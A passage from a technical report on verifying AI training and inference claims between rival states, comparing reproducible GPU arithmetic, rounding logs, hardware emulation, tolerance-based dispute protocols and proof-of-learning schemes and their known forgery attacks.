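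Cryptographic proofs may also replace Verde for some of these uses. When Arun and colleagues dismissed them in 2025 as requiring too much computation, proving one forward pass of a model with 125 million weights took more than a minute. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and then prove that a particular response came from it. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that it can prove the outputs of a model with 400 billion weights at 110 tokens per second on a single H100 graphics processor. A buyer who receives such a proof doesn't need a second provider or have to assume that one of the two is honest. FlashProve is a system for inference, so it doesn't remove the need for something like Verde in training.

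### Evidence for training

The evidence for training comes from much smaller models. Arun and colleagues implemented the dispute protocol and measured how fast training ran with their reproducible operators. They trained all the weights of two models, one with 1 billion weights and the other, DistilBERT, with 66 million. Their graphics processors didn't have enough memory to train the 8-billion-weight model in full, so they fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small number of additional weights and leaves the originals unchanged. Each of these jobs ran on a single graphics processor, with batches of two to eight examples.

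These benchmarks show that reproducible training is possible at a tolerable speed at that scale. They measure the operators but not the time or network traffic of a complete dispute. The 6% and 1% figures for re-running come from the formula for evenly spaced checkpoints. There is little reason to doubt the arithmetic, but a real dispute would also involve loading checkpoints, hashing intermediate tensors and waiting for the slower provider. A trillion-weight model would be a thousand times larger than the largest one in the full training tests, and its developers would have to spread it over many processors.

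*Verification of Machine Learning Programs via Bitwise-Reproducible Operators*, a poster by Arun and nine colleagues at New York University and Gensyn, won the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *Best Poster Award* (2026). A poster gives only a short account of a project, so the prize is stronger evidence that security researchers are interested in the work than that they have reviewed it thoroughly. The day before the symposium opened, more than 100 researchers and engineers met nearby to discuss how outsiders could verify claims about AI systems. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of the meeting by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proving which model is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. It lists evidence about training, such as how much computation a developer used, as a direction for future research.

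## Can the same training run give the same bits on different hardware?

Verde requires honest providers to produce identical bits, but with ordinary software they often don't. Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the computer rounds after every addition, and the order of addition can change the total.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives two examples with three numbers each. The table below shows the results converted to decimals. FP32 stores each number in 32 bits, or about seven significant digits, and FP16 stores each in 16 bits, or about three.

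| Numbers | Order of addition | Total in FP32 | Rounded to FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, −0.1, 0.2 | as listed | 0.2000000030 | 0.19995 |
| 0.1, −0.1, 0.2 | last two swapped | 0.2000000179 | 0.19995 |
| 10.02, 13.162813186645508, 0.2 | as listed | 23.3828144 | 23.390625 |
| 10.02, 13.162813186645508, 0.2 | last two swapped | 23.3828125 | 23.375 |

In the first example, 0.1 and −0.1 cancel exactly if the computer adds them first. If it adds 0.1 and 0.2 first, it has to round their sum, and the error remains after it subtracts 0.1. Rounding to FP16 then removes the difference between the two totals. In the second example, rounding to FP16 increases the difference from about 0.000002 to about 0.016, because one total falls exactly halfway between two FP16 values and the other falls just above, so they round in opposite directions.

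Longer sums have more possible totals when the order of addition varies. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025), Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results.

### Why chips add in different orders

A matrix multiplication in a language model produces millions of entries, each a sum of thousands of products. To save time, a graphics processor (GPU) may divide one of these sums among several cores and then add their partial totals. According to Srivastava and colleagues, GPU models differ in the number and size of their computing units and in the size and speed of their memory, so software divides the work differently on each.

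The chip determines part of the order in which numbers are added. Cankaya (2026) explains in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the matrix multiplication on Nvidia's AI chips, add products in groups of a fixed size. An A100 adds eight products at a time to the running total, and other generations group them differently.

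*OPEN-1B*, a technical report from Gensyn (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), lists several causes of different bits besides the order of addition. Some programs compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, but Nvidia's don't by default. Each platform also has its own random number generator, so the same seed can give different starting weights.

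Even a single chip can give different results when it repeats a calculation. In an operation called an atomic add, each core adds its partial total to a shared number as soon as it is ready, so the order of the additions depends on which core finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab says that language models rarely need atomic adds to produce an answer. Online AI services give varying answers mainly because they process many users' requests together, and the software divides its sums differently depending on the number of requests. The lab sent the model Qwen3-235B the same prompt 1,000 times, with random sampling turned off, and got 80 different answers. After it replaced the operations with versions whose results don't depend on the number of requests, all 1,000 answers were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing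 the number or type of GPUs also changes models' answers.

A computation is much easier to reproduce on the same hardware and software than on different hardware or software. Cankaya got identical results from A100s rented from two different cloud companies. But switching from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent on the same type of chip.

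### How one bit makes an honest party look dishonest

If one weight differs in its last bit after a training step, the model's outputs at the next step may differ slightly, which changes the measured error and then the corrections to many other weights. The following step starts with all these differences and adds more.

*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2026) describes how a small error spread through a training run on about a thousand GPUs at the Chinese company ByteDance. At step 3,080, a faulty operation corrupted a few rows of a table on one GPU. At the next step, the model's average error differed from that of a correct run by only 0.00001. By the time the two runs visibly diverged, most of the GPUs held wrong numbers. Experts then spent five days looking for the cause and did not find it.

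That was a bug, but harmless rounding differences spread the same way. When Srivastava and colleagues trained an image classifier on three types of Nvidia GPU, with the same seed and data order, its accuracy ranged from 89.9 to 90.7 percent. The three models were about equally good, but they had different weights and therefore different hashes.

Verde would treat a rounding difference between chips as cheating. If one honest provider used an A100 and another an H100, the referee would repeat the first operator on which their results differed, using its own chip. If the referee's result matched the A100's, the H100's owner would lose its stake because its hardware rounded differently. If the result matched neither, the referee would have evidence against both providers. Under an international agreement, an honest party in this position would face an accusation of breaking a treaty.

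Cankaya warns that if honest results vary, a cheating prover can blame a suspicious difference on rounding. A verifier could accept results that differ slightly, but it would then have to decide how large a difference to allow. Researchers have also tried to make honest results identical by fixing the order of operations, recording how numbers were rounded, or imitating the original chip in software.

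### Fixing the order of operations

The most direct solution is for every chip to add in the same order. Arun and colleagues credit Microsoft's RepDL, from 2023, as the first open-source library to do this for neural networks. Their own library, RepOps, extends the approach to training and running language models such as Llama. It multiplies two matrices, A and B, roughly like this:

```
for each row i of A:             any order, in parallel
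    for each column j of B:      any order, in parallel
        total = 0
        for k = 1, 2, ..., K:    always in this order
            total = total + A[i,k] × B[k,j]
        C[i,j] = total
```

The entries of C don't depend on each other, so a GPU can compute many of them at once. Only the sum inside each entry has to follow a fixed order. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices still gives a million entries that can be computed in parallel, so the method slows the computation less than one might expect. For large matrices, the extra time settled at about 35% on Nvidia's T4 and 60–70% on its RTX 3090. Small matrices leave more of the chip idle, and at a size of 256 the extra time was around 200%.

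For whole models, Arun and colleagues measured the following extra time compared with PyTorch, the standard software:

| GPU | Model | Running the model | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| T4 (16 GB) | DistilBERT | 74% | 258% |
| T4 (16 GB) | Llama, 1 billion weights | 218% | 374% |
| A100 (40 GB) | DistilBERT | 84% | 312% |
| A100 (40 GB) | Llama, 1 billion weights | 58% | 67% |
| A100 (80 GB) | Llama, 8 billion weights | 98% | 126% (LoRA only) |

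These tests ran each job on a single GPU and used only Nvidia hardware and FP32 arithmetic. Developers usually train large models with 16 bits per number or fewer, because tensor cores are much faster at low precision. The 67% overhead is relative to FP32 training, so the overhead relative to normal practice is larger.

Gensyn went beyond most of these limits in September 2026 with Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Donaghy and colleagues trained it on 400 billion tokens (short pieces of text) using 48 H100s. They also released a tool that can replay any training step on a single Nvidia GPU, an Apple chip, or an ordinary x86 or ARM processor.

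This required controlling more than the arithmetic inside each chip. The order of the training data depends only on the seed, so it stays the same whatever the number of GPUs. Random numbers depend only on the seed and a position in the sequence. At each step, the GPUs add up their separate corrections to the weights in a fixed order. Each machine adds the corrections from its eight GPUs in numerical order, and the machines then combine their totals in pairs, then pairs of pairs. A replay on one device computes the 48 GPUs' shares one after another and adds the results in the same pattern.

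Open-1B also uses 8-bit integers for most of its matrix multiplication. Adding integers involves no rounding, so the tensor cores can add them in any order and get the same result, as long as the total fits in the available bits. The remaining operations still use floating-point arithmetic in a fixed order.

Reproducibility was expensive, as these training speeds show:

| Software | Tokens per second, 8 GPUs | Tokens per second, 48 GPUs | Slowdown at 48 GPUs |
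|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | 1,136,000 | none |
| RepOps, 16-bit | 23,600 | 129,100 | 8.8 times |
| RepOps, 8-bit | 42,100 | 217,500 | 5.2 times |
| RepOps, 8-bit, with a hash at every step | 40,000 | 169,400 | 6.7 times |

Donaghy and colleagues put the slowdown from reproducibility at about five times, excluding hashing. The real run hashed every step and took 27.8 days of computing, whereas it would have taken about four at PyTorch's speed. They expect to eliminate nearly all of the hashing time by moving hashing onto the GPUs, which would still leave a slowdown of about five times. That figure may understate the slowdown, because the machines were connected by a slow network that held PyTorch back more than RepOps. On a single machine, where the network has no effect, the 8-bit version was 6.8 times slower.

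The resulting model was also somewhat worse: its final prediction error was about 0.2 nats (a standard unit for this error) higher than that of a 16-bit PyTorch model with the same design and data. Low precision made training unstable, so the team had to change how the model converts weights to integers.

At the measured speeds, an auditor with one H100 could check a typical step by replaying it in about 15 minutes, but replaying the whole run would take nearly two and a half years. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many volunteers each check a few steps.

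*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) goes further and uses integers for every operation. A small language model gave identical results on an Apple ARM processor and an AMD x86 processor. A model with 106 billion weights gave the same result on three networked machines as on one. However, the system only runs trained models and does not train them, and Karim has shown agreement between a GPU and a CPU only for a single matrix multiplication.

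### Recording how numbers were rounded

Srivastava and colleagues let each chip add numbers in its own order and correct the differences afterwards. The trainer and the auditor both compute each layer's output in a more precise format than the model needs, such as 64 bits for an FP32 model, and then round it. Their results usually differ only in the extra digits, so rounding usually gives both the same value.

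The exception is a number close to the halfway point, where rounding changes direction. Suppose both parties round to whole numbers. If the trainer computes 2.4999 and the auditor 2.5001, the trainer gets 2 and the auditor gets 3. To prevent this, the trainer records that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too. But copying the direction for every number would create new mismatches. If the trainer has 3.0001 and the auditor has 2.9999, both already round to 3, and copying "down" would give the auditor 2. The trainer therefore records a direction only for numbers near the halfway point and writes "ignore" for the rest.

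Srivastava and colleagues tested the method by training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch and fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, on Shakespeare. The trainer and auditor ended with identical weights in every pairing of three Nvidia GPUs (the A40, the Titan Xp and the RTX 2080 Ti). The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

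The main drawback is the size of the logs. After compression, each training step produced 96 megabytes of logs for ResNet-50 and 20 megabytes for GPT-2. The ResNet-50 run took roughly 78,000 steps, so its logs total about 7.5 terabytes, for a model of less than 100 megabytes. GPT-2's logs took about 40 kilobytes per token. At that rate, training Open-1B on its 400 billion tokens would have produced around 16 petabytes, and a larger model would probably need more per token.

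The auditor used almost none of this data, correcting only about 20 to 25 numbers per step, but the trainer doesn't know in advance which ones will need correcting. Rounding more coarsely reduced the corrections to zero in these tests, which suggests that the logs could be much smaller, but nobody has shown how to predict which entries the trainer can safely leave out.

A dishonest trainer could also abuse the log. If it knows which GPU the auditor will use, it can find the numbers that the auditor might round either way and choose the direction for each. With n such numbers, it can choose among up to 2ⁿ slightly different models, and the auditor will accept any of them. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to insert a backdoor of the trainer's choice, because all of these models still come from the agreed data and settings. The differences between the models were also smaller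 than those caused by shuffling the data. The researchers still leave the effects of deliberate manipulation as an open question. This leeway hardly matters for an agreement that limits computation, since all of these models take the same number of operations to train.

Arun and colleagues raise the more basic objection that nothing guarantees chips will differ only in the extra digits. A larger difference would make honest runs diverge despite the log. The published method also covers only one GPU at a time, and Srivastava and colleagues leave training across many GPUs to future work.

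### Imitating the chip in software

Cankaya asks the prover to change very little. Most inference on Nvidia chips already gives the same bits every time if the conditions are the same. The prover can therefore use its normal software and record those conditions:

- the exact type of chip
- the model's weights, in the format used to run it
- how the model was divided among chips
- the versions of all the software, including any custom operations
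- the number of requests processed together at each step

A verifier with the same chips and software can repeat the computation directly. Otherwise, it can use Cankaya's emulator, which runs on ordinary processors and reproduces the GPU's rounding at every step. The emulator adds numbers in the same groups as the tensor cores and combines the groups in the same order as Nvidia's software. GPUs also use their own approximations for functions such as exponentials. Cankaya ran one of these on every possible 32-bit input and stored the results in a 4-gigabyte table.

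In tests with the language model Qwen3 4B, the emulator matched Nvidia's L40, L40S, A100 and H100 GPUs. For the attention layers, which are the hardest part, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values in a test on a 4,000-token text.

This avoids a slowdown and also makes rounding errors useful as evidence. These errors depend on the chip, the software and often the number of requests, so a prover that secretly processes extra requests may change the bits. A library like RepOps removes this information by design.

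The method fails if the result depends on which core finishes first. In Cankaya's inference tests, this happened only with certain operations for models compressed to integers. Training is harder because some widely used software for the backward pass relies on atomic adds. The GPUs must also combine their corrections to the weights at every step, which can also make the result depend on order. Deterministic alternatives exist, but Cankaya tested and emulated only inference. The emulator also doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading models. In these, a router sends each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. Cankaya inspected the code of one such model and found that the emulator already supports every kind of arithmetic it needs.

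### Does current practice remove the cost objection?

Shavit thought a prover would readily accept an overhead of 1 percent but might resist one of 20 percent. If developers already train deterministically for their own reasons, a treaty could add almost no overhead.

Some AI developers have already built systems that give reproducible results. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 models describes a library of deterministic operations that also give the same result regardless of the number of requests. DeepSeek reports that the library adds minimal overhead overall and negligible overhead when generating text. Cankaya adds that leading developers already prefer deterministic operations in training because they make runs more stable and easier to reproduce. Zhou and colleagues recount that Google's engineers built the training system for PaLM so that restarting from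 any checkpoint gave identical bits.

Thinking Machines Lab published more detailed figures, mainly for inference. Its matrix multiplication ran about 20% slower than Nvidia's own library. Generating 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds after some optimisation, about 62% longer than the 26 seconds it took with standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports cutting this overhead to about 34% with the same basic operations in different software.

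Thinking Machines Lab also ran a small reinforcement learning experiment. In this kind of training, one program generates the model's answers and another updates the weights, and rounding differences between the two can make training collapse. When the two programs agreed bit for bit, training remained stable without the usual correction, which gives developers their own reason to want exact agreement. Exactly reproducible generation could also help with a problem Shavit raised, that reinforcement learning creates much of its data during the run, because an inspector could create the same data again.

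Zhou and colleagues at ByteDance are less optimistic, calling complete determinism too costly, if not infeasible, for the company's production systems. A guarantee of determinism would be fragile because ByteDance uses several kinds of chips and frequently updates its software. Its tool, OpGuard, controls only the most common causes of variation, such as random seeds, the choice of operations and the order in which GPUs combine their results. It then compares two runs to find the first tensor that differs. This partial control was enough to compare real training runs bit for bit, including runs that used different training software. Over eight months, OpGuard helped diagnose 20 production bugs, often in minutes instead of days.

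However, OpGuard is a debugging tool, and its comparisons would need strengthening for a treaty. It summarises each tensor with an XOR checksum, which is fast but easy to forge, because a prover could change some numbers and adjust others to keep the checksum the same. A verifier would need cryptographic hashes such as SHA-256, and hashing in Open-1B took about a fifth of the training time.

The overhead objection is therefore much weaker if the verifier can replay the run on the same kind of hardware and software. It still applies if the verifier wants to use different hardware, because the only published training run of any size that matched bits across different hardware was five to seven times slower than normal. Neither DeepSeek's nor Thinking Machines Lab's overhead figures show that another vendor's chips would produce the same bits.

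The evidence also depends on the kind of training. ByteDance's comparisons show that runs on many GPUs can be repeated on a controlled setup. Open-1B trained on 48 GPUs and was designed for exact replay on other hardware. It is also the best evidence for low-precision training, though its 8-bit method keeps the weights in a 16-bit format and produced a somewhat worse model.

Mixture-of-experts training is the largest gap. A tiny rounding difference can make the router choose a different expert, so the two runs perform different calculations on that token. Zhou and colleagues found production bugs in which a one-bit routing error later produced arrays of the wrong size. They can compare such runs on a controlled setup. But Open-1B has no experts, and no comparable demonstration shows mixture-of-experts training giving the same bits on different vendors' hardware.

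### What rival states would have to adopt and check

Gensyn can require every provider in its marketplace to install the same library, but a government would find it harder to impose software on a rival. The three methods require different concessions.

The prover must adopt a fixed-order library before training starts and accept the slowdown. Open-1B took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. That is less than half of the 10²² FLOP at which monitoring would begin under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and about 1/250 of the treaty's upper limit. A prover would need five to seven times as many chips to finish a permitted run as quickly as it could without the library. Most governments would probably find that unacceptable for their largest projects, although a future library could be faster.

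Rounding logs would require higher-precision arithmetic and huge amounts of storage. Emulation would be easiest for the prover, which would only have to keep accurate records and avoid operations that depend on timing. But the prover would have to disclose its exact software, including custom operations it may regard as trade secrets.

Somebody would also have to check the library the parties used. Matching runs show that the library gives consistent results, but a hidden flaw would affect both runs in the same way. RepOps is proprietary, so neither side could currently inspect it in full. The parties may be able to solve this problem, because a fixed order of operations completely determines the answer. If they published the order for every operator, each could write its own library and test it against the other's, so neither would have to run code written by its rival or by a private company.

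A verifier might not have the type of chip the prover used, and rivals may be unwilling to sell each other their best chips. With a fixed-order library, the verifier can use any supported chip. With ordinary deterministic software, the verifier needs the same type of chip or an emulator. If the prover supplies the chips, the verifier has to consider whether those chips might falsify the replay.

Building an emulator takes detailed knowledge of the hardware. Cankaya relied on other researchers' studies of Nvidia's tensor cores and made further measurements on real chips. Those researchers have also studied some AMD chips, but a country that designs its own chips would have to provide samples or exact descriptions.

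Speed is the other limitation of emulation. For inference, Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 sequences a day from a model with 100 billion active weights would take about three of AMD's largest server processors, before allowing for an emulation overhead of at least ten times. Under the same assumptions, replaying a thousandth of a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, or 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, would keep roughly 1,000 of these processors busy for about a month. A government could afford that, but nobody has yet built an emulator for training. For now, a verifier with different chips can expect matching bits only if the prover has trained with a library such as RepOps.

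## Can a dispute be settled when honest results differ slightly?

Bit-for-bit matching requires either slow reproducible software or a verifier with the prover's exact chips and programs. A verifier could instead accept small differences and reject only those too large to come from rounding. Both sides could then keep their own hardware and their fastest software, but they would have to agree on a margin. Honest parties could be accused of cheating if the margin is too narrow, and cheating could go undetected if it is too wide.

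*TAO* (tolerance-aware optimistic verification; Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to disputes like Verde's. A dispute narrows to a single operator, as in Verde, but the two parties' numbers don't have to be equal. Instead, every operator has two error margins, one calculated from the rules of floating-point arithmetic and one measured on real chips.

### Two margins for every operator

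The calculated margin relies on IEEE 754, the standard that governs floating-point arithmetic on most chips. In FP32, each basic operation can be off by at most about one part in 17 million. Call this limit u. When a chip adds n numbers, the errors can build up, but only to about:

error ≤ (n − 1) × u × (sum of the numbers' absolute values)

The limit holds for any order of addition, so it doesn't depend on the chip. It is also very generous, because it covers the case where every rounding error is as large as possible and points in the same direction. For 4,096 numbers of roughly size 1, it allows an error of about 1. Real errors mostly cancel. If they are independent and as likely to go up as down, the total grows with the square root of n, and in this example it stays below about 0.06 more than 99.9% of the time. Yao and colleagues use both the worst-case bound and a tighter probabilistic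 one.

To set the measured margin, they ran 50 inputs through each model on different Nvidia GPUs and compared every operator's outputs between each pair of chips. They recorded the size that half of the differences stayed below, the size that 90% stayed below, and so on up to the largest. For each of these levels, they took the highest value across all inputs and pairs of chips, then tripled it for safety. The model's owner publishes a commitment to these margins before anyone uses the model, so nobody can change them during a dispute.

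### Searching without exact matches

If a challenger re-runs the network and gets a result outside the measured margin, the provider divides the list of operators into consecutive slices and commits to the inputs and outputs of each. The challenger re-runs the slices and names the first one whose output is outside the margin. The provider divides that slice again, and they continue until one operator remains, with inputs both sides accept.

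The challenger can settle the dispute in two ways. If the output appears to fall outside the calculated margin, the challenger demands a proof that it lies within that margin, and a provider who can't supply one loses. If the output is within the calculated margin but outside the measured one, the challenger asks a committee to decide. Each member runs the operator, compares the result with the provider's, and votes on whether the difference is acceptable.

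TAO's committee has little to compute, but more than half of its members must be honest. This is a stronger assumption than Verde's, which needs one honest provider and a referee that follows the rules. Verde's referee can decide alone because a reproducible operator has only one correct output. In TAO, each committee member's chip may produce a slightly different output, and a corrupt majority could clear a dishonest provider or convict an honest one.

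TAO's margins also mean that the search could find no faulty operator behind a wrong answer, because small deviations could add up while every operator stayed within its margin. This can't happen in Verde, where a wrong final result always means that some operator's output was wrong. Yao and colleagues found no such build-up in honest runs. Differences between chips were typically between 0.000001 and 0.00001, and they were no larger late in the network than early on.

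### How much room the margins leave

Honest errors may cancel where deliberate ones would not, so Yao and colleagues also attacked their own system. The attacker knew the model, the input and the margins, and looked for small changes that would flip the model's answer without leaving the margin at any operator. The targets were the image classifier ResNet-152 and two language models, BERT-large and Qwen3-8B. The researchers grouped the attacks by how close the false answer was to winning in the first place. This table gives the success rate in the group where attacks worked best:

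| Margin | ResNet-152 | BERT-large | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Measured, loosened threefold | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Calculated, probabilistic | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Calculated, worst case | 0% | 58.6% | 12.6% |

The measured margins also caused no false alarms in honest runs on 1,000 inputs. For the two language models, they were 100 to 1,000 times narrower than the calculated margins, which explains the difference in security. The paper's summary gives 2.4% as the highest attack success rate under the calculated margins, but that figure applies only to the probabilistic version. Only the worst-case bound makes no assumptions about how errors are distributed, and it let through more than half of the attacks in one group. Parties who can't agree on a committee would therefore have to choose between this loose bound and a tighter one that depends on a statistical assumption.

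TAO adds little to the provider's running time. Qwen3-8B took 0.3% longer to run with the settings that TAO requires than without them. In a dispute, the challenger's search took between 0.39 and 1.24 times the computation of one forward pass, on top of the pass that revealed the problem. This range covers all four models in the overhead tests, which were the three above and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Halving the list each time took 11 to 13 rounds, and dividing it into 12 slices reduced this to about three for BERT-large.

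These figures come from forward passes in FP32. Developers commonly use a 16-bit format called bf16, which rounds about 65,000 times more coarsely, so the margins would probably have to be much wider. For discrete choices, such as routing in mixture-of-experts models, Yao and colleagues suggest that the parties agree in advance on a rule for near-ties, but they didn't test any models of this kind. They also outline a version for training, with two phases like Verde's, but haven't tested it.

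### Checking inference with a margin

Other schemes use margins without a dispute game. The verifier repeats the computation and decides whether the provider's record is close enough. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), a method from the decentralized-AI company Prime Intellect, has the provider record some of the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. For every 32 tokens, the provider saves the 128 largest activations from the last layer in a compressed form of 258 bytes. The largest values are the most useful because rounding disturbs them least.

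The verifier feeds the finished text through the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating it token by token, and compares the activations with those in the record. Each activation is stored as a power of two and some digits. TOPLOC accepts the record if at most 38 of the 128 values have a different power of two and the digits of the rest are close enough. In tests with different GPUs and software, honest runs had at most 28 values with a different power of two. Runs with a hidden instruction to praise tacos had at least 67, and runs with a substituted model had at least 125.

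TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, though Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after looking at the numerical errors in their own hardware tests. They expect slight fine-tuning and small changes to prompts to be much harder to detect. The method also can't identify which model wrote the text, so a provider could have a cheap model write the answer, run the expensive model over it once, and submit activations that pass.

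*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) allows for small differences between honest results by checking the choice of each token. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software usually adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest total. If the verifier knows the random seed, it can add the same noise and should nearly always pick the same token as an honest provider. Suppose the verifier's totals are 7.31 for "cat" and 7.30 for "dog", and the provider chose "dog". Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.01, but not a gap of 3. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average in honest runs.

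In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With about 300 tokens, DiFR could almost perfectly distinguish the correct model from one whose weights the provider had compressed to 4 bits. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, which was storing the model's working memory of the text in 8 bits. A second version of DiFR compares compressed activations, as TOPLOC does, and needed two tokens to detect the 4-bit model. This version sends 25 to 75% less data than earlier methods but, like TOPLOC, doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens.

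DiFR works less well when the verifier must allow for many kinds of hardware. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, combining honest results from A100 and H200 chips widened the margin so much that the standard test missed a small change in how randomly the model chose its tokens. The test detected it when both parties used the same setup, and a different way of averaging the gaps also helped.

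Running the same model honestly, but with software from the company Hugging Face, produced differences about as large as those from the 8-bit memory, which the researchers were treating as a violation. They left that software out of their main analysis and concluded that users must decide for themselves which differences to tolerate. Two governments would have to negotiate that decision, which a customer can make alone.

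### Why small differences matter more in training

A verifier checking inference starts from text that both sides have already fixed. Rounding errors carry over only slightly from one token to the next, whereas in training they grow from step to step.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, measured how much these differences grow during training. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-20, for 78,000 steps, then repeated the training with the same starting weights and data order. They compared the resulting differences in weights with the distance between two models trained from different starting weights. Repeating a single step produced a difference of about 0.001 of that distance, and repeating the entire run produced a difference of about 0.95 of it.

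A margin wide enough to accept an honest repeat of a full run would accept almost any result. Jia and colleagues concluded that exact repetition was impossible and that a verifier should instead check short segments, each starting from a saved checkpoint. Gensyn's Open-1B has since shown that a run can be repeated exactly if it is designed for that, but training is much slower. For ordinary training software on mixed hardware, checking short segments against a margin is still the obvious method, and proof-of-learning shows how it can fail.

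### How proof-of-learning failed

Jia and colleagues wanted a model's owner to be able to prove they had trained it, for instance after somebody stole a copy. Before repeating any training segments, the verifier runs a statistical test of whether the starting weights look random. The threshold for accepting a segment has to be larger than any honest error but smaller than the distance between unrelated models.

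To save computation, the verifier repeats only the segments with the largest changes in weights. Jia and colleagues expected a forged history to contain sudden jumps, because the forger would have to reach the stolen weights without doing all the training. They tried several ways of forging a history, and none took less computation than honest training, but they couldn't prove that no such way exists.

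Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) reported in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that they could forge a training history that a verifier would accept, using much less computation than training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), who included several of the inventors of proof-of-learning, found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that this attack depended on lenient settings. One experiment testing the attack allowed a 10% difference after 100 steps, and a stricter verifier could have stopped it. But the group then developed attacks that needed less computation and worked across different settings.

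Fang and colleagues traced the problem to three unproven assumptions. The first was that one fixed threshold could separate the noise in honest training from cheating. The amount of noise depends on the hardware, the software and the stage of training, and nobody has a precise model of it. A threshold that accepts the noisiest honest step is too loose to rule out cheating at the other steps.

The second assumption was that a few segments could represent the whole run. Because the verifier always chose the segments with the largest changes, a forger could predict which ones it would check and make sure those were valid. Choosing segments at random would remove this advantage, although a small random sample can still miss a forgery confined to a few segments.

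The third assumption was that knowing the final weights doesn't make it easier to invent a path to them. Fang and colleagues couldn't prove this, but they found no practical attack based on this assumption alone. Scaling the threshold to the size of each change stopped all the attacks known at the time, but they concluded that nobody could build a provably secure version without a better understanding of how neural networks learn.

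Small deviations allowed at each step can add up over a training run. A threshold for single steps of ResNet-20 has to allow at least the honest error of about 0.001. If a forger could use that full allowance in the same direction every time, 1,000 steps would cover the distance between two unrelated models, and the training run had 78,000 steps. This is only a rough guide, because training might undo some of these deviations or amplify them. Still, a verifier can check every step, find each one acceptable, and have little assurance about the run as a whole. Exact matching avoids this problem because it allows no deviation at any step.

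One response has been to assume a less determined attacker. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) assumes that participants cheat only when it is profitable, which makes sense for people who earn money by training models but is questionable for states.

### Committing to the data first

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces proof-of-training-data, which keeps the checkpoints and the repeated segments but makes it harder to invent a training history. The prover has to fix the random seed and the order of the data in advance, so it can't choose convenient starting weights or rearrange the data afterwards to lead to a particular model.

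The verifier can also check every segment with a test that takes little compute. A model temporarily does better on examples it has just seen than on similar examples it hasn't. If the developer used the data it declared for the segment between two checkpoints, the model's advantage on that data should jump at the second checkpoint and then fade. By testing a small sample, the verifier can estimate the largest share of the declared data that the developer could have skipped. The verifier repeats the training for only a few segments, such as those that look suspicious, and judges the error in each relative to how far the weights moved during that segment.

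In experiments with language models, these tests caught all the known attacks on proof-of-learning that could work at scale. They added as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original training, close to the 1% that Shavit thought a prover would readily accept. The memory effect appeared in GPT-2 and two Pythia models, and was clearer in the Pythia model with 1 billion weights than in the one with 70 million.

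Choi and colleagues also set themselves a harder task than Jia and colleagues had. A forger in proof-of-learning wants to use less compute than the original training did, so an attack that needs more isn't a threat. But a government hiding a violation might be willing to use more, so proof-of-training-data is meant to withstand any computationally feasible attack.

This is unproven, and Choi and colleagues describe their tests as heuristics. They expect that a verifier who repeats only a small part of the work will miss changes to a few examples. They also assume that the verifier can see the training data and weights and will keep them secret, an arrangement that a rival state would be unlikely to accept.

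### What a margin would mean for rival states

The strongest argument for a margin is that neither side would have to use the other's software. A country with its own chips could train with whatever operators run fastest on them, and an overhead like TAO's 0.3% would be barely noticeable.

This room for cheating matters more under some rules than others. If an agreement limits only computation, changing a few last digits gains the prover nothing, as with rounding logs. A false history would be much more useful to a state that had trained for longer than the agreement allowed, because it could show a shorter run ending at the real weights. Attacks on proof-of-learning produced something very similar. Committing to the data and seed before training would make such a history harder to forge.

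The parties would also argue about the thresholds. In TAO, the model's owner measures and publishes them. Under an agreement, the owner would be the prover, and would have an incentive to measure them on its noisiest hardware and software to get the widest margins. The verifier could repeat the measurements only if it had the same chips. All the chips in TAO's tests came from Nvidia, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that new devices or software could push honest results outside the old margins. Each upgrade could therefore reopen the negotiations. Jia and colleagues suggested the law could set the threshold for proof-of-learning, but no legislature has that authority over two great powers.

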